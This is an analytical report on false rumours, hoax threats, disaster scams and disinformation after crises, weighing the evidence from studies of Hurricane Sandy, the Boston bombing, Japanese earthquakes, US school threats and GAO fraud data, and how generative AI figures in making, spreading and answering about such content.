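# Hoaxes, Scams and Disinformation after Disasters and Attacks, and What Generative AI Changes

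## What makes a public crisis an opening for deception?

Deception after disasters and attacks covers the false reports, faked pictures, fraudulent appeals and propaganda that circulate during a public emergency, such as an earthquake, a mass shooting, a terrorist attack or the first days of a war. Each of these opens a crisis window, a period of hours to weeks when people need far more information and help than reliable sources can supply. Much of the false material comes from frightened people repeating what they have heard. The rest comes from people exploiting the confusion for money, influence or amusement. Both groups can now use generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request.

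According to the *World Disasters Report 2026* from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), the 2005 edition followed the Indian Ocean tsunami and treated information as a form of aid, when the concern was that people had too little of it. Twenty years later, the federation calls harmful information a crisis in its own right and holds that AI lowers the barrier for malicious actors. That judgement gives the direction of change but leaves open how much has changed.

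### Rumours, falsehoods, hoaxes and scams

A rumour is a circulating, unverified report that may turn out to be true. Many are spread in good faith. A week after floods in 1955, the people of Port Jervis, New York, fled town after hearing that a dam was about to break. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani recounts the case in the encyclopedia article *Rumor* and notes that several residents took it upon themselves to warn everyone they could reach.

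Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person sharing it. Some organisations, including the IFRC, use the word only for falsehoods shared without intent to deceive. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, a false claim spread on Twitter, now X, that the rain might contain harmful chemicals and that people should carry umbrellas. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016) cite it in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* as a rumour that mattered because people were following the updates to stay safe.

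Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive. After the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia in late 2025, a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda shared a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person or event, in which a survivor appeared to be staging his injuries. According to *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026), the deepfake received more than 10 million views.

A hoax threat is a false report or threat of an attack or emergency that draws a real response. In 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and falsely reported that a bomb at the White House had injured Barack Obama. US stock prices fell in response.

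Scams aim at money, goods or personal data. The simplest disaster scam is an appeal for victims whose organiser keeps the donations.

One person can invent a post to deceive, and thousands can then repeat it because they believe it. In the first hours, nobody can tell who is lying and who is mistaken. In *Rumors Have Rules* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), Emma Spiro and Kate Starbird of the University of Washington therefore recommend that responders use the term "rumour", which lets them discuss a post without judging its truth or the motive behind it. Responders who judge wrongly lose credibility.

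### The information gap

The information gap is the difference between what the public wants to know about an event and what anyone has confirmed. It opens because demand for information grows much faster than facts can be verified. Hardly anyone searched for Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas, until a gunman attacked its Baptist church in November 2017. A graph in *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) shows searches for the name almost flat from September to December of that year, except for one spike at the shooting.

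Zubiaga and colleagues measured how long rumours take to be confirmed or debunked, using tweets about nine news stories from 2014 and 2015, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting in Paris, the Sydney café siege and the Germanwings air crash. Journalists on the team picked 330 rumour threads from the widely retweeted posts and, where they could, marked the tweet that settled each one. Of these, 159 proved true, 68 proved false and 103 stayed unverified. The median true rumour took about two hours to settle, while the median false one took more than 14.

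Most retweets of an unverified rumour came in the first few minutes, and they faded within twenty minutes. Posts that supported an unverified rumour were retweeted the most, and denials the least.

The medians probably understate how long verification took. The journalists found a tweet that settled the matter for only 129 of the 227 rumours that eventually proved true or false, and some of the others may have been settled after collection stopped. Four of the nine stories were not crises (one concerned a secret concert by the singer Prince). Still, false rumours took much longer to settle than true ones, plausibly because one official can confirm that something happened, but establishing that nothing happened takes a search.

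### Why people fill the gap themselves

The best-known rule about rumour comes from the Second World War. Allport and Postman (1960), in *The Basic Psychology of Rumor*, a paper that first appeared in 1945, hold that rumours circulate in proportion to the importance and the ambiguity of their subject. The usual notation is

R ∼ i × a

where R is the amount of rumour in circulation, i the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a the ambiguity of the evidence. The two factors multiply, so if either is close to zero there should be little rumour, however large the other. The score of a televised final matters to millions, but nobody needs a rumour to learn it. A crisis drives both factors up at the same moment.

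The two psychologists found a test of the rule almost by accident. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, many Americans believed that the government was hiding the true losses. On 20 February 1942 the researchers asked about 200 college students whether the losses were greater than the official report had stated, and 68 percent said they were. Three days later President Roosevelt devoted a radio speech to denying the rumours. On 25 February the researchers put the same question to an equivalent group. The importance of the subject had hardly changed in five days, but the speech had supplied evidence, so the rule predicted that fewer of the students it reached would believe the rumours. About 44 percent of the students who had heard or read the speech believed them, compared with about two thirds of those who had not.

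*Rumors and Propaganda Broadcast On Radio Aid Axis, Allport Thinks*, a Harvard Crimson report from the time, gives 48 percent for the second group as a whole. The two figures are consistent if about one student in six had missed the speech.

This is decent but imperfect support for the ambiguity half of the rule. Students decided for themselves whether to follow the speech, and those who did may have trusted Roosevelt more to begin with. The question also measured belief, whereas the rule concerns how much rumour circulates, and nobody varied importance. Shibutani concluded that the formula names the right variables but that no one has ever demonstrated the exact relationship between them. It is safer to use the formula to predict whether rumour will rise or fall than to calculate by how much.

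Distrust may help explain the 44 percent who heard the President and still did not believe him. Allport and Postman attributed the Pearl Harbor rumours partly to distrust of the administration and of wartime censorship. People who distrust an official source can remain in doubt even after hearing its answer, so ambiguity can come from distrust as well as from a shortage of news.

In *Improvised news*, Shibutani (1966) describes rumour as a way for a group to solve a problem together. He argues that when demand for news exceeds what the usual channels supply, people in a crisis arrive at a "working orientation" by turning to one another, pooling what they know and settling on the version that seems most plausible.

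This conflicts with what Allport and Postman concluded from their laboratory work, in which one person described a slide to another, who told the next, and so on. About 70 percent of the details were lost within five or six retellings. Shibutani counters with field studies. Among American soldiers in the South Pacific, many reports grew more accurate as they spread, because the men checked what they heard and stopped listening to unreliable tellers.

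Both results can hold, since people in a laboratory chain cannot ask questions and the soldiers asked many. In Shibutani's account, the important variable in disasters is excitement. People use familiar networks and weigh reports critically when excitement is mild, but when it is intense, new channels form, people become less critical and the content of rumours follows their mood. They therefore check least when a mistake would do them the most harm. He also observes that planting a rumour is hard, because the group reworks it into whatever its members find plausible. Exploiting rumours that are already circulating has apparently worked better.

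### Data voids

Search engines have a similar weakness. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's Bing coined the term "data void" for searches that turn up few or no results, and developed the idea with the researcher danah boyd. An engine ranks what exists, so if almost nothing reliable exists for a name, whoever publishes first can reach the first page of results. On Bing, users go past that page on fewer than 3 percent of queries.

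Within hours of the Sutherland Springs shooting, a loose network of political activists began posting the name of the town, and then that of the gunman, alongside "Antifa", the label for militant anti-fascist groups. They posted on Twitter and the forum site Reddit, knowing that search engines rely on those sites when they have nothing better to show. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) describes how they also used inauthentic accounts, which hide who runs them, to ask journalists leading questions. The association reached the first page of search results and the engine's automatic suggestions. Newsweek then ran the headline "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media", and search pages cut off "According to Far-Right Media".

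The mechanism is credible because the account comes from people with an inside view of search, but they don't count how many searchers saw or believed the claim. In the fuller 2019 edition, Golebiewski and boyd list breaking news as one of five kinds of void, the one that legitimate reporting eventually fills, though only after manipulators have exploited it.

### Money, fear, anger and an audience

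Crises attract deception partly because facts are missing, but also because people want to give money quickly to strangers, often through organisations they do not know. Survivors hand over personal details to get relief payments. The IFRC describes aid scams as attempts to obtain money, resources or sensitive information, and adds that disinformation often helps these scams by creating urgency.

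Fear leads people to act on information before they check it. PreventionWeb, a United Nations information service on disaster risk, points out that confusion, fear and uncertainty make communication both vital and fragile, and that a false report about the timing of a hazard can delay an evacuation. Fear also makes people look for explanations. *The New Disaster Frontier* (Erokhin and Landicho, 2025) cites research in which conspiracy talk rose with earthquake magnitude.

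Anger may drive rumours more than fear does. Of 1,000 rumours from across the United States in 1942, Allport and Postman report that 66 percent expressed hostility towards some group, 25 percent fear and 2 percent a wish. They suggest that blaming someone both explains distress and relieves it. The country was at war, and the proportions after a flood could be quite different. After an attack by an unidentified person, though, the information people lack is whom to blame.

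A crisis also leads millions of people to search for the same few words on the same afternoon, and an audience that large is useful for almost any purpose.

### Who uses the opening

Money motivates the widest range of people, from fraudsters who collect donations to publishers who earn money from clicks. After a car drove into crowds at Liverpool FC's victory parade in 2025, 40 percent of the speculation that the suspect was an immigrant or asylum seeker came from inauthentic accounts. Stockwell, a researcher at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, infers from their behaviour that they wanted engagement that platforms convert into income. The evidence of a financial motive is stronger for Channel3Now, a website that published a false name for the Southport attack suspect before the 2024 riots. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* reports that its operators set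 it up through a service that markets AI-written content to people seeking "passive income". The same article puts the number of AI-generated "news" sites at about 2,089, in 16 languages.

States want to discredit an enemy or shift blame, and they often work through proxies, outlets or individuals who hide where a story began. The Bondi image was used to support the claim that Israeli intelligence had staged the attack.

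Extremists hope that curious people who look up a much-reported killing will find their sites and become recruits. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015, wrote that his radicalisation began when he looked up one such killing and then searched for a phrase about black crime. The first site he reached belonged to a white supremacist group. A killer's manifesto is poor evidence of what radicalised him, but Roof's does describe this route.

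Some people spread falsehoods for fun. Trolls post false or inflammatory material to provoke a reaction, and Shibutani noted long before the internet that bored people entertain themselves by passing on rumours they do not believe.

These motives overlap, and readers can seldom identify them from the content. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalls that conspiracy theorists, supplement salesmen and hate mongers refined the same search tricks for "attention, money, and ideological conversion". A post that blames a migrant for an attack may come from a committed racist or from someone paid per view.

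### Where AI can enter

Stockwell identifies three stages of crisis content at which AI can play a part: making it, spreading it, and answering people's questions about it. Stockwell counts at least 14 crises since Southport that have involved AI in some harmful way. The count includes only events where AI turned up, so it can't be used to work out what share of crises involve AI.

Generative AI can produce pictures, video or sound of things that did not happen. During the conflict between Israel and Iran in 2025, both sides circulated AI-generated videos of missile strikes on cities. AI can also produce false images when nobody intends to deceive. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk, amateur detectives used AI tools to sharpen the FBI's blurry pictures of the suspect. The tools estimated the missing detail, and in some versions changed the shape of the man's face and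 his shirt.

AI-driven news sites scrape trending posts and rewrite them as polished articles, which makes rumours look like reporting. Networks of automated accounts then push these articles to large numbers of people.

The data void recurs at the answering stage. An event that began an hour ago is absent from a chatbot's training data, so the chatbot searches the web and uses whatever it finds. According to boyd, the search engines of the 2010s never indicated when there was too little information, because their designers had built them to return something. Stockwell finds that chatbots also answer when information is scarce, in a more personal and authoritative tone. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into X, misidentified recycled footage from an airport in Sudan as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. Chatbots can also wrongly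 confirm fakes from the making stage, as when Grok told users after the Bondi attack that a deepfake image of the shooting was authentic.

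## Do false claims and hoax threats rise after disasters and attacks?

False claims and hoax threats nearly always increase after disasters and attacks in the studies that have counted them, as we would expect if people fill gaps in information with whatever they have. The best evidence concerns threats against American schools, because some of those records cover the periods before and after a particular shooting. The evidence on false posts is weaker because most studies start collecting them when the disaster strikes, so they have no earlier period for comparison. Nearly all the falsehoods in these studies were made without AI, so they are a fair test of whether falsehoods cluster after such events regardless of AI.

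### Fake sharks and false suspects

Reviews tend to treat it as settled that false claims rise after disasters. Komendantova and Erokhin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools in Misinformation Management during Natural Disasters*, write that earthquakes and hurricanes often trigger misinformation and support this with a table of cases. One is a rumour during Hurricanes Harvey and Irma that evacuation shelters would check people's immigration status. The cases are real, but a list of false claims that followed disasters would look much the same even if such claims were no more common then than at other times.

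*Faking Sandy* (Gupta, Lamba and colleagues, 2013) was one of the first careful counts of fake pictures shared during a disaster. It examined 1.78 million tweets from 1.2 million users about Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in October 2012. The paper relied mainly on a Guardian list of real and fake pictures to identify eight fakes, including one of a shark swimming through a flooded street, and found 10,350 tweets that linked to them. About 86 percent of these tweets were retweets, and thirty accounts generated 90 percent of the retweets. The pictures had been on Twitter for about 12 hours before they spread widely. Only 11 percent of the retweets passed from an account to one of its followers, and the paper concluded that people often find such material through search and trending topics.

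The 10,350 tweets are about 0.6 percent of the collection. This is a minimum, because the count covers only eight pictures and no false written claims.

Burgess, Vis and Bruns, in *How many fake Sandy pictures were really shared on social media*, studied the same storm and got very different percentages. They collected just under 250,000 tweets with the hashtag #sandy from the four hours around landfall and identified the 50 most tweeted images, which appeared in 19,447 tweets. About 43 percent of those tweets carried a picture whose authenticity somebody had questioned, but only two of the pictures were fakes, and they appeared in 2,854 tweets, or about 15 percent. Other doubted pictures, such as one of water pouring into the Ground Zero construction site, were real. The figure for Sandy is therefore 0.6, 15 or 43 percent, depending on whether the researcher divides by all tweets or by those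 with the most popular images, and on whether a doubted picture counts as a fake.

The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 killed three people and led to a four-day hunt for the bombers. For *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014) collected 10.6 million tweets over six days. They chose three rumours that had proved false and coded each distinct tweet about them as misinformation, a correction or something else.

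The biggest rumour held that an eight-year-old girl had died while running the marathon. It began as a misunderstanding, since a child had died but as a spectator, and within minutes another user attached a picture of an unrelated girl. Starbird and colleagues counted 90,668 tweets that repeated the story and 2,046 that corrected it, or 44 to 1. A claim that the US government had staged the attack drew 3,793 tweets, 18 for every correction. The third rumour named Sunil Tripathi, a missing student who had died weeks before the attack, as one of the bombers. It went from 40 tweets in ten minutes to 4,690 after users claimed to have heard his name on the police radio, and reached 22,819 in all, about five for every correction.

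Together the three rumours account for about 1.1 percent of the tweets. The real share of false material could be well above that, since Boston produced other rumours. The sample is also missing tweets from the busiest periods, when Twitter capped the collection at 50 tweets a second, and from several times when the system went down.

A much higher figure for Boston also circulates. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Wake of the Boston Marathon Bombing* (2013) reported that Gupta, Lamba and a third researcher classified 29 percent of nearly 8 million tweets as rumours and fake content, and only 20 percent as accurate information. In their paper's abstract, the researchers give those figures only for the most viral content. Posts usually have to be striking to go viral, so the most shared posts are a poor guide to the rest.

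### When the count rises and the share falls

These studies show that a great deal of false material circulates after a disaster or an attack, but they can't show that falsehood becomes more common. Suppose people write 10,000 posts about a town in an ordinary week, of which 100 are false. In the week after an earthquake, they write 200,000, of which 1,000 are false. A researcher who counts false posts will find a tenfold increase, while one who calculates their share of all posts will find that it has halved, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

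Both results would be correct, and which one matters depends on the purpose. Rescuers who have to check every false report care about the count, while the share comes closer to what an ordinary reader faces. (A better measure for the reader would weight each post by its views, since one false post with three million views outweighs thousands that nobody opened.)

Counts of fact-checks are a worse guide than counts of posts, because they also depend on how much effort goes into checking. Suppose fact-checkers normally examine five of the town's 100 false posts. After the earthquake, editors assign more staff, and the fact-checkers examine 50. The number of published fact-checks rises tenfold even if there are still only 100 false posts.

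A sound test therefore needs a baseline, meaning the same measurement for the same subject before the event. It also needs a denominator, such as all posts on that subject, so that an increase in posts is not mistaken for an increase in the share that are false. It needs comparisons with disasters that drew little notice and with busy news days without a disaster, such as an election, to separate the effect of a crisis from the effect of attention. Posts must be checked the same way throughout, ideally by the same people judging a random sample. None of the Sandy or Boston studies has a baseline.

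### Japan's earthquakes

The best comparison comes from Japan, where the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state research institute, ran a system that automatically sorted disaster reports on X. The *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan*, from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, compares the system's results for the Noto Peninsula earthquake of 1 January 2024 with those for the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake.

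| | Kumamoto, 2016 | Noto, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster reports | 19,095 | 16,739 |
| Requests for rescue | 573 | 1,091 |
| Estimated false requests | 1 | 104 |
| False share of requests | 0.2% | 9.5% |

In this case, both the number and the share of false requests rose at least fiftyfold. These figures are estimates, because the system read only 10 percent of Japanese posts. The institute identified false requests by looking for addresses that do not exist and for matches with reported hoaxes, so it may have misjudged some of them. The comparison is also between two disasters, not between a disaster and an ordinary week. Still, sampling and classification errors would have to be enormous to account for the gap between one false request and 104.

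This contrast is evidence against a simple rule that disasters bring out hoaxers. Kumamoto was a major earthquake, and almost all of its rescue requests were genuine, although there were other hoaxes, most famously a post about an escaped lion. The most likely reason for the change between 2016 and 2024 is money. X began sharing revenue with account holders in 2023, and a representative of the institute, quoted in *False Information Common in X Posts About Noto Peninsula Earthquake*, pointed to a growing number of users who post copied or false content to gain views. Researchers at the University of Tokyo estimated that about 90 percent of the accounts posting duplicates after Noto belonged to people who did not normally use Japanese. With only two earthquakes to compare, though, nobody can separate the effect of payment from that of a larger user base or weaker moderation.

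Counts of posts about a third earthquake include a baseline from before it struck, but not the total number of posts about it. A magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Kumamoto again on 28 July 2026. The Straits Times' *Claims of man-made quake spread online in Japan after Kumamoto disaster* (2026) reports that posts on X containing the Japanese phrase for "artificial earthquake" rose from hundreds in the days before the disaster to about 10,000 on the day itself and about 38,000 the next day. Many of these posts refuted the claim, and the figures do not separate them from the rest. The total number of posts about the earthquake must also have soared.

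The theory that earthquakes are artificial recurs in Japan. X counted about 100,000 posts mentioning an artificial earthquake after the Noto earthquake, along with about 350 soliciting fake donations. After a magnitude 7.7 earthquake off the Sanriku coast, some users blamed a research ship that was drilling elsewhere, according to Adnkronos' *False Info Spreads on Social Media after Japan Quake*. In March 2026, four months before the Kumamoto disaster, the Seismological Society of Japan added a page section to its website explaining why the idea is unrealistic. At least for this claim, an earthquake seems to revive a belief that people already hold.

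Some false posts send rescuers out. The Japan Times (2024) describes a man whom police suspected of writing around a dozen posts on the day of the Noto earthquake, claiming that his family was trapped under a collapsed house. He had copied an address in Wajima from a map on his phone. A reader in another prefecture alerted the city government, and police officers went to the address and found no collapsed house and nobody injured. Such a post is a hoax threat, and hoax threats are better documented than rumours because somebody has to respond to them.

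### Threats against schools

On 20 April 1999 two students murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado. In the next 50 days, school districts in Pennsylvania, more than a thousand miles away, reported 354 threats of violence to the state's emergency management agency. *Threats of School Violence in Pennsylvania After Media Coverage* (Kostinsky, Bixler and Kettl, 2001) compares this with the one or two threats a year that administrators estimated they had received before. More than half of the 354 came within ten days of the massacre, and over a third came on the eighth, ninth and tenth days.

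The baseline is what administrators remembered, and people forget threats that led to nothing. In May, officials told Education Week (1999) that police and principals were reacting quickly to incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, and that schools see a run of pranks and threats every spring anyway. But for faulty memory alone to explain the difference, schools would have to have received hundreds of threats every few weeks before Columbine, and most of the 354 threats arrived in a burst that a seasonal pattern would not produce.

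Reported school threats and violent incidents rose after the shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida, where 17 people died on 14 February 2018. *30 days since Parkland* (Klinger and Klinger, 2018) gives an average of 59.4 threats and incidents per school day in the month after the shooting, compared with 13.2 over the previous 108 school days. The counts come from media reports logged for a non-profit safety organisation. Threats stayed between 65 and 107 a day for the first seven weekdays, then declined to 11 and 15 on the last two days of the series, about the level before the shooting.

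After the Parkland shooting, the daily rate of violent incidents in schools rose much less than the rate of threats. Klinger and Klinger (2018), in *Violent Threats and Incidents in Schools*, count 136 violent incidents in the part of the school year before the shooting and 142 in the shorter part after it, while threats rose from 10.2 to 24.2 a day. Guns found on school grounds rose from 28 to 49, which could mean more guns or more searching.

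Klinger and Klinger acknowledge that they miss threats that no newspaper or broadcaster reported, and they argue that this only strengthens their findings. It does strengthen their finding about the total, but it could also exaggerate the rise after Parkland, since a threat that local reporters ignored in January might have made the news in late February. Reporters in the first days after Parkland also had so many threats to cover that they often lumped them together, which would hide part of the peak. Nobody knows which error is larger.

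Hospital records avoid the problem of news coverage. Haddad and colleagues reviewed the files of every child who came to one hospital's psychiatric emergency service in the six weeks before and after the Parkland school shooting. A larger proportion of the children seen after the shooting had threatened mass violence at school, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (P = .0164; Healio, *Threats of school violence increase after school shootings with heavy media attention*, 2021). The study is rare in having both a baseline and a denominator. However, it covers only one hospital, and worried teachers may have referred children they would previously have sent home with a warning.

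After a student killed four people at Apalachee High School in Georgia on 4 September 2024, FBI officials in Houston said they had received more hoax threats against schools in the following three weeks than in the previous three years, according to The Independent's *Schools are being bombarded with hoax shooting threats*. In the same month, Education Week (2024) found no national data on the increase. School violence experts gave it several explanations, including copycats, greater vigilance, social media trends and possibly foreign actors.

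These figures also depend on the time of year. Threats start high at the beginning of each school year and then slow down, a school safety official told KCUR (2024), so a September should be compared with other Septembers. That comparison can still mislead if one of the years was unusual. Los Angeles Times' *The rise in school shooting threats is alarming* (2021) gives 151 shooting threats for September 2021, against an average of 29 for that month in the three previous years. One of those years was 2020, when the pandemic had closed many school buildings, which probably lowered the average. The 2021 rise also didn't follow a recent attack on the scale of Parkland, so large rises can happen without one.

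The answer also depends on what officials count. Experts told Chalkbeat (2026) that tips about violent threats tend to spike after nationally publicised shootings, including the one at Apalachee. Yet Philadelphia's school district verified 16 percent fewer "serious threat incidents" in the 2024–2025 school year than in 2022–2023. The number of tips reflects people's alarm at least as much as the number of threats. Threats also aren't always hoaxes. In *An Exploration of K–12 School Shooting Threats in the United States*, Peterson, Densley and colleagues studied 1,000 shooting threats and could not tell in 40 percent of them whether the person had been serious or joking.

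### A single surge or a chain

A wave of threats can arise in two ways. In a one-off surge, many people react separately to the same shooting, and the threats fade as it leaves the news. In contagion, one threat prompts another. Let n be the average number of further threats that each threat prompts. One original threat then grows into

1 + n + n² + … = 1 / (1 − n)

threats in all, provided n is below 1. If a shooting directly inspires 100 threats and n is zero, the total stays at 100. If n is 0.5, the total is 200, and half of them would never have happened without the others. The distinction has practical weight. If n is high, publicity about each threat does damage of its own, and keeping quiet about threats would prevent some of the later ones. In a pure surge it would achieve little.

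The timing of threats hints at whether people are reacting directly to an attack or imitating earlier threats. Direct reactions should peak almost at once, whereas a chain of imitation takes time to build. In Pennsylvania, threats peaked more than a week after Columbine, which suggests that students were imitating each other as well as the killers, and Kostinsky and colleagues attribute the cluster to imitation. After Parkland, threats also peaked about nine days later, but they had already reached 93 on the first day, so most of that wave looks like a direct reaction. Neither study estimates n or records whether the people who made threats knew of earlier ones. A delayed peak could also come from parents and teachers learning to report threats.

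Counts can also mislead because one person can make hundreds of threats, which look the same in the totals as threats from many imitators. In autumn 2001 letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. An FBI official told Congress that November that the bureau had responded to more than 7,000 suspicious letters within weeks, compared with at most a few hundred threats a year previously involving any chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The 7,000 include reports from frightened people who had found spilled sugar or talcum powder, so the figure is a better measure of fear than of hoaxing. Among the real hoaxes, a single anti-abortion extremist posted more than 500 letters with fake anthrax to clinics.

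The false active-shooter calls to American universities in August 2025 pose the same difficulty. They began on 21 August at Villanova University in Pennsylvania and the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, and within days callers had reported imaginary gunmen at a dozen or more campuses. An online group calling itself Purgatory claimed responsibility. No publicised attack had set the calls off. The mass shooting that dominated the news that month, at a Catholic church in Minneapolis, happened on 27 August, after most of the calls. The start of term and the group's search for notoriety explain the timing better. Two weeks later, on the day after the killing of Charlie Kirk, several historically Black universities locked down because of threats that the FBI described as hoaxes. Only this second wave fits the expected pattern of hoaxes following an attack.

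Swatting is making a false emergency call to send armed police to a chosen address, and some callers have used synthetic voices. In 2023, the technology site Motherboard reported that an account called Torswats was selling such calls and making them with a computer-generated voice. The teenager behind the account, who made more than 375 hoax calls, later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to four years in prison. It is unclear from this case how many other callers use synthetic voices, or whether dispatchers believe a synthetic voice more readily than a human one.

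The totals give no sign that voice generators have increased hoax calls to schools. Klinger and Klinger's counts for the Educator's School Safety Network show that swatting and false reports at American schools fell sharply between the 2022–2023 and 2024–2025 school years, while such tools became cheaper and better. The network finds the decline hard to explain but attributes part of it to more prosecutions and stiffer penalties.

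## How do scammers use disasters, and what has AI changed?

After a disaster, scammers target donations in the first days, relief payments over the next weeks, and insurance and rebuilding money for months or years after that. Each attracts different kinds of fraud. AI can help with some of them, mainly fake appeals and the impersonation of officials. Few recorded complaints mention AI, but complaints are a poor way of detecting its use.

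The fullest recent account is *Disaster Assistance Scams*, published in May 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. The report covers scams against survivors and people trying to help them, and treats fraud against government programmes as a separate problem.

### From the first donations to the last repairs

Fake donation appeals are the first scams to appear after a disaster, because scammers need only an audience to run them. They mostly target people outside the disaster area who want to help. The Los Angeles wildfires began on 7 January 2025, and by 14 January California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC (2025), was publishing screenshots of scams circulating on social media. According to HuffPost's *LA Fire Donation Scams Are Everywhere*, people who had lost their homes reported fake crowdfunding campaigns that used their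 photographs, and Kim Kardashian warned followers about impostors raising money in her name.

Scammers target survivors when relief programmes open. Some pose as staff of FEMA, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and charge for inspections or applications that are free. Others collect a survivor's name, address and Social Security number and use them to claim aid. When the survivor applies, the money has already gone to someone else.

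Identity theft can stay hidden for longer when it involves a relief loan. Ullrich (2024), in *Hurricane Helene Aftermath*, notes that victims may learn of a loan in their name only months later, when the lender asks for repayment. Ullrich, dean of research at the cybersecurity college SANS.edu, sees little that people can do to protect themselves, because relief programmes deliberately pay quickly and correct errors later.

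Scammers target displaced families with ads for homes that do not exist or are not for rent, and collect money before the families find out. They also offer, for an upfront fee, to renegotiate the mortgages of homeowners who have fallen behind on payments. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, a security specialist told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that survivors were already receiving bogus offers for flood-damaged homes at prices too good to be true.

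Of the scams that follow disasters, repair fraud lasts longest. A state emergency office told GAO that repairs after a flood usually finish fairly quickly, while rebuilding after a fire can take two to three years, which gives dishonest contractors more time to operate. After Hurricane Ian struck Florida in September 2022, one unlicensed contractor signed more than 38 contracts with Sarasota County residents for carports, sheds and screened rooms between January and April 2023. The contractor took deposits of $1,500 to $15,000, totaling over $100,000, and never began the work. A court sentenced the contractor to five years in prison.

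Insurance money can attract large frauds. After Hurricane Michael hit Albany, Georgia, in 2018, a scammer posed as a public adjuster, someone who negotiates an insurance claim on the policyholder's behalf, and sent a church's insurer inflated claims and forged documents. The insurer paid millions of dollars, most of which never reached the church. The scammer was sentenced to almost 20 years. This fraud relied on personal contact and paperwork, which suggests that some of the costliest scams have little need for AI.

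### What the complaints show

The National Center for Disaster Fraud, part of the US Department of Justice, was for many years the main federal collector of complaints about disaster fraud. The US Government Accountability Office cites a June 2025 online survey of 2,093 adults, conducted by the Harris Poll for an accountants' institute, in which an estimated 37 percent had experienced scams or fraud after a disaster.

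| Kind of scam | Complaints referred, 2023–2024 | Reported in the 2025 poll |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | 2,167 | 14% |
| Home repair or contractor | 120 | 8% |
| Insurance | 90 | 10% |
| Government impersonation (in the poll, bogus government assistance) | 68 | 11% |
| Charity | 63 | 10% |

Identity theft accounts for 86 percent of the complaints in these five categories but is only slightly ahead in the poll. GAO warns against using the poll to compare kinds of fraud because its participants were not a random sample. Still, the most likely explanation for such a wide gap is that some victims have more reason to complain than others. A survivor whose relief has gone to a thief finds out and has to report it to get help, while someone who gave $50 to a fake appeal may never learn it was fake.

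The centre's categories also make its complaint data harder to interpret. Staff could file one complaint under several headings, had no precise definitions to follow, and could choose vague labels such as "other fraud". The "identity theft" category includes cases that are not scams by GAO's definition, because the thief bought or stole the details from a data breach without ever contacting the survivor.

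Police figures for fake charities are far higher than 63. The FBI's *Beware of Charitable Fraud Related to Mass Casualty and Disaster Events* (2025) reports more than 4,500 complaints and about $96 million in losses for 2024 from fraudulent charities, crowdfunding accounts and disaster relief campaigns. These figures include appeals with no connection to any disaster. The average loss is roughly $21,000 per complaint, far more than most people give to an appeal, so a few very large losses probably dominate the total, and small donors seem to be largely missing from the complaints.

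The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), from its Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists only 662 complaints under "charity" for 2025, down from 4,500 the year before. Such a large drop is more likely to come from a narrower category than from a real decline, so the bureau's annual figures do not settle the matter.

### The 77 percent figure

GAO's *After A Disaster, Survivors May Get Hit Again By Scammers* (2026), a blog post about the agency's report, states that as many as 77 percent of survivors experienced a possible scam within a month of the disaster. The figure is accurate but easy to misread. It comes from the Household Pulse Survey, which the Census Bureau ran from 25 June to 22 July 2024.

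The 77 percent figure is the top of a range. The full report estimates that between 61.5 and 77.3 percent of adults driven from their homes by a disaster in the past year encountered a possible scam, which puts the central estimate at about 69 percent. Most people who live through a disaster stay in their homes. Displaced people have more to repair, rent and claim, so they probably attract more scammers.

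*A predictive model for household displacement duration after disasters*, which uses the same survey, reprints its question about scams. The Census Bureau asked to what extent, in the first month after the disaster, people had experienced each of several problems, including food shortages, fear of crime and "offers that seemed like a scam". Respondents could answer "not at all", "a little", "some" or "a lot". The estimate therefore counts people who suspected an offer was a scam, even if it was a single dubious text message, and does not measure how many lost money.

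The share is lower under stricter definitions. Rumbach and McTarnaghan (2023), in *More than 3 million Americans were displaced by a disaster*, analysed twelve earlier rounds of the survey and found that about half of displaced respondents had received some or a lot of such offers. The consumer finance site ValuePenguin also analysed the survey and found that 30.4 percent had received a lot of them. That share was 47.7 percent among displaced people without a high school education, though this figure comes from a smaller group.

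Only 6.5 percent of the people invited to the 2024 round responded. About one adult in 70 had been displaced, so roughly a thousand of the 70,429 respondents would have answered the question about scams. People who had encountered a scam may have been more likely to respond, or less likely because they were busy rebuilding.

The survey's larger weakness is its lack of a baseline. The Census Bureau asked only displaced people, and Americans receive suspicious calls and messages in ordinary months too. If half of all adults would report a dubious offer in an ordinary month, the disaster would account for only about 19 of the 69 percentage points. The survey is good evidence that displaced people commonly receive offers they distrust, but weak evidence of how much a disaster adds.

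GAO concludes that nobody knows how common disaster scams are. Many victims don't report them because they feel ashamed, think reporting is useless, or don't know whom to tell. Agencies that receive complaints use different categories and seldom record whether a disaster was involved. *Consumer Protection*, GAO's testimony to Congress (Bagdoyan, 2026), reports that at least 13 federal agencies work against scams without a common definition or strategy.

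### Web addresses registered after a crisis

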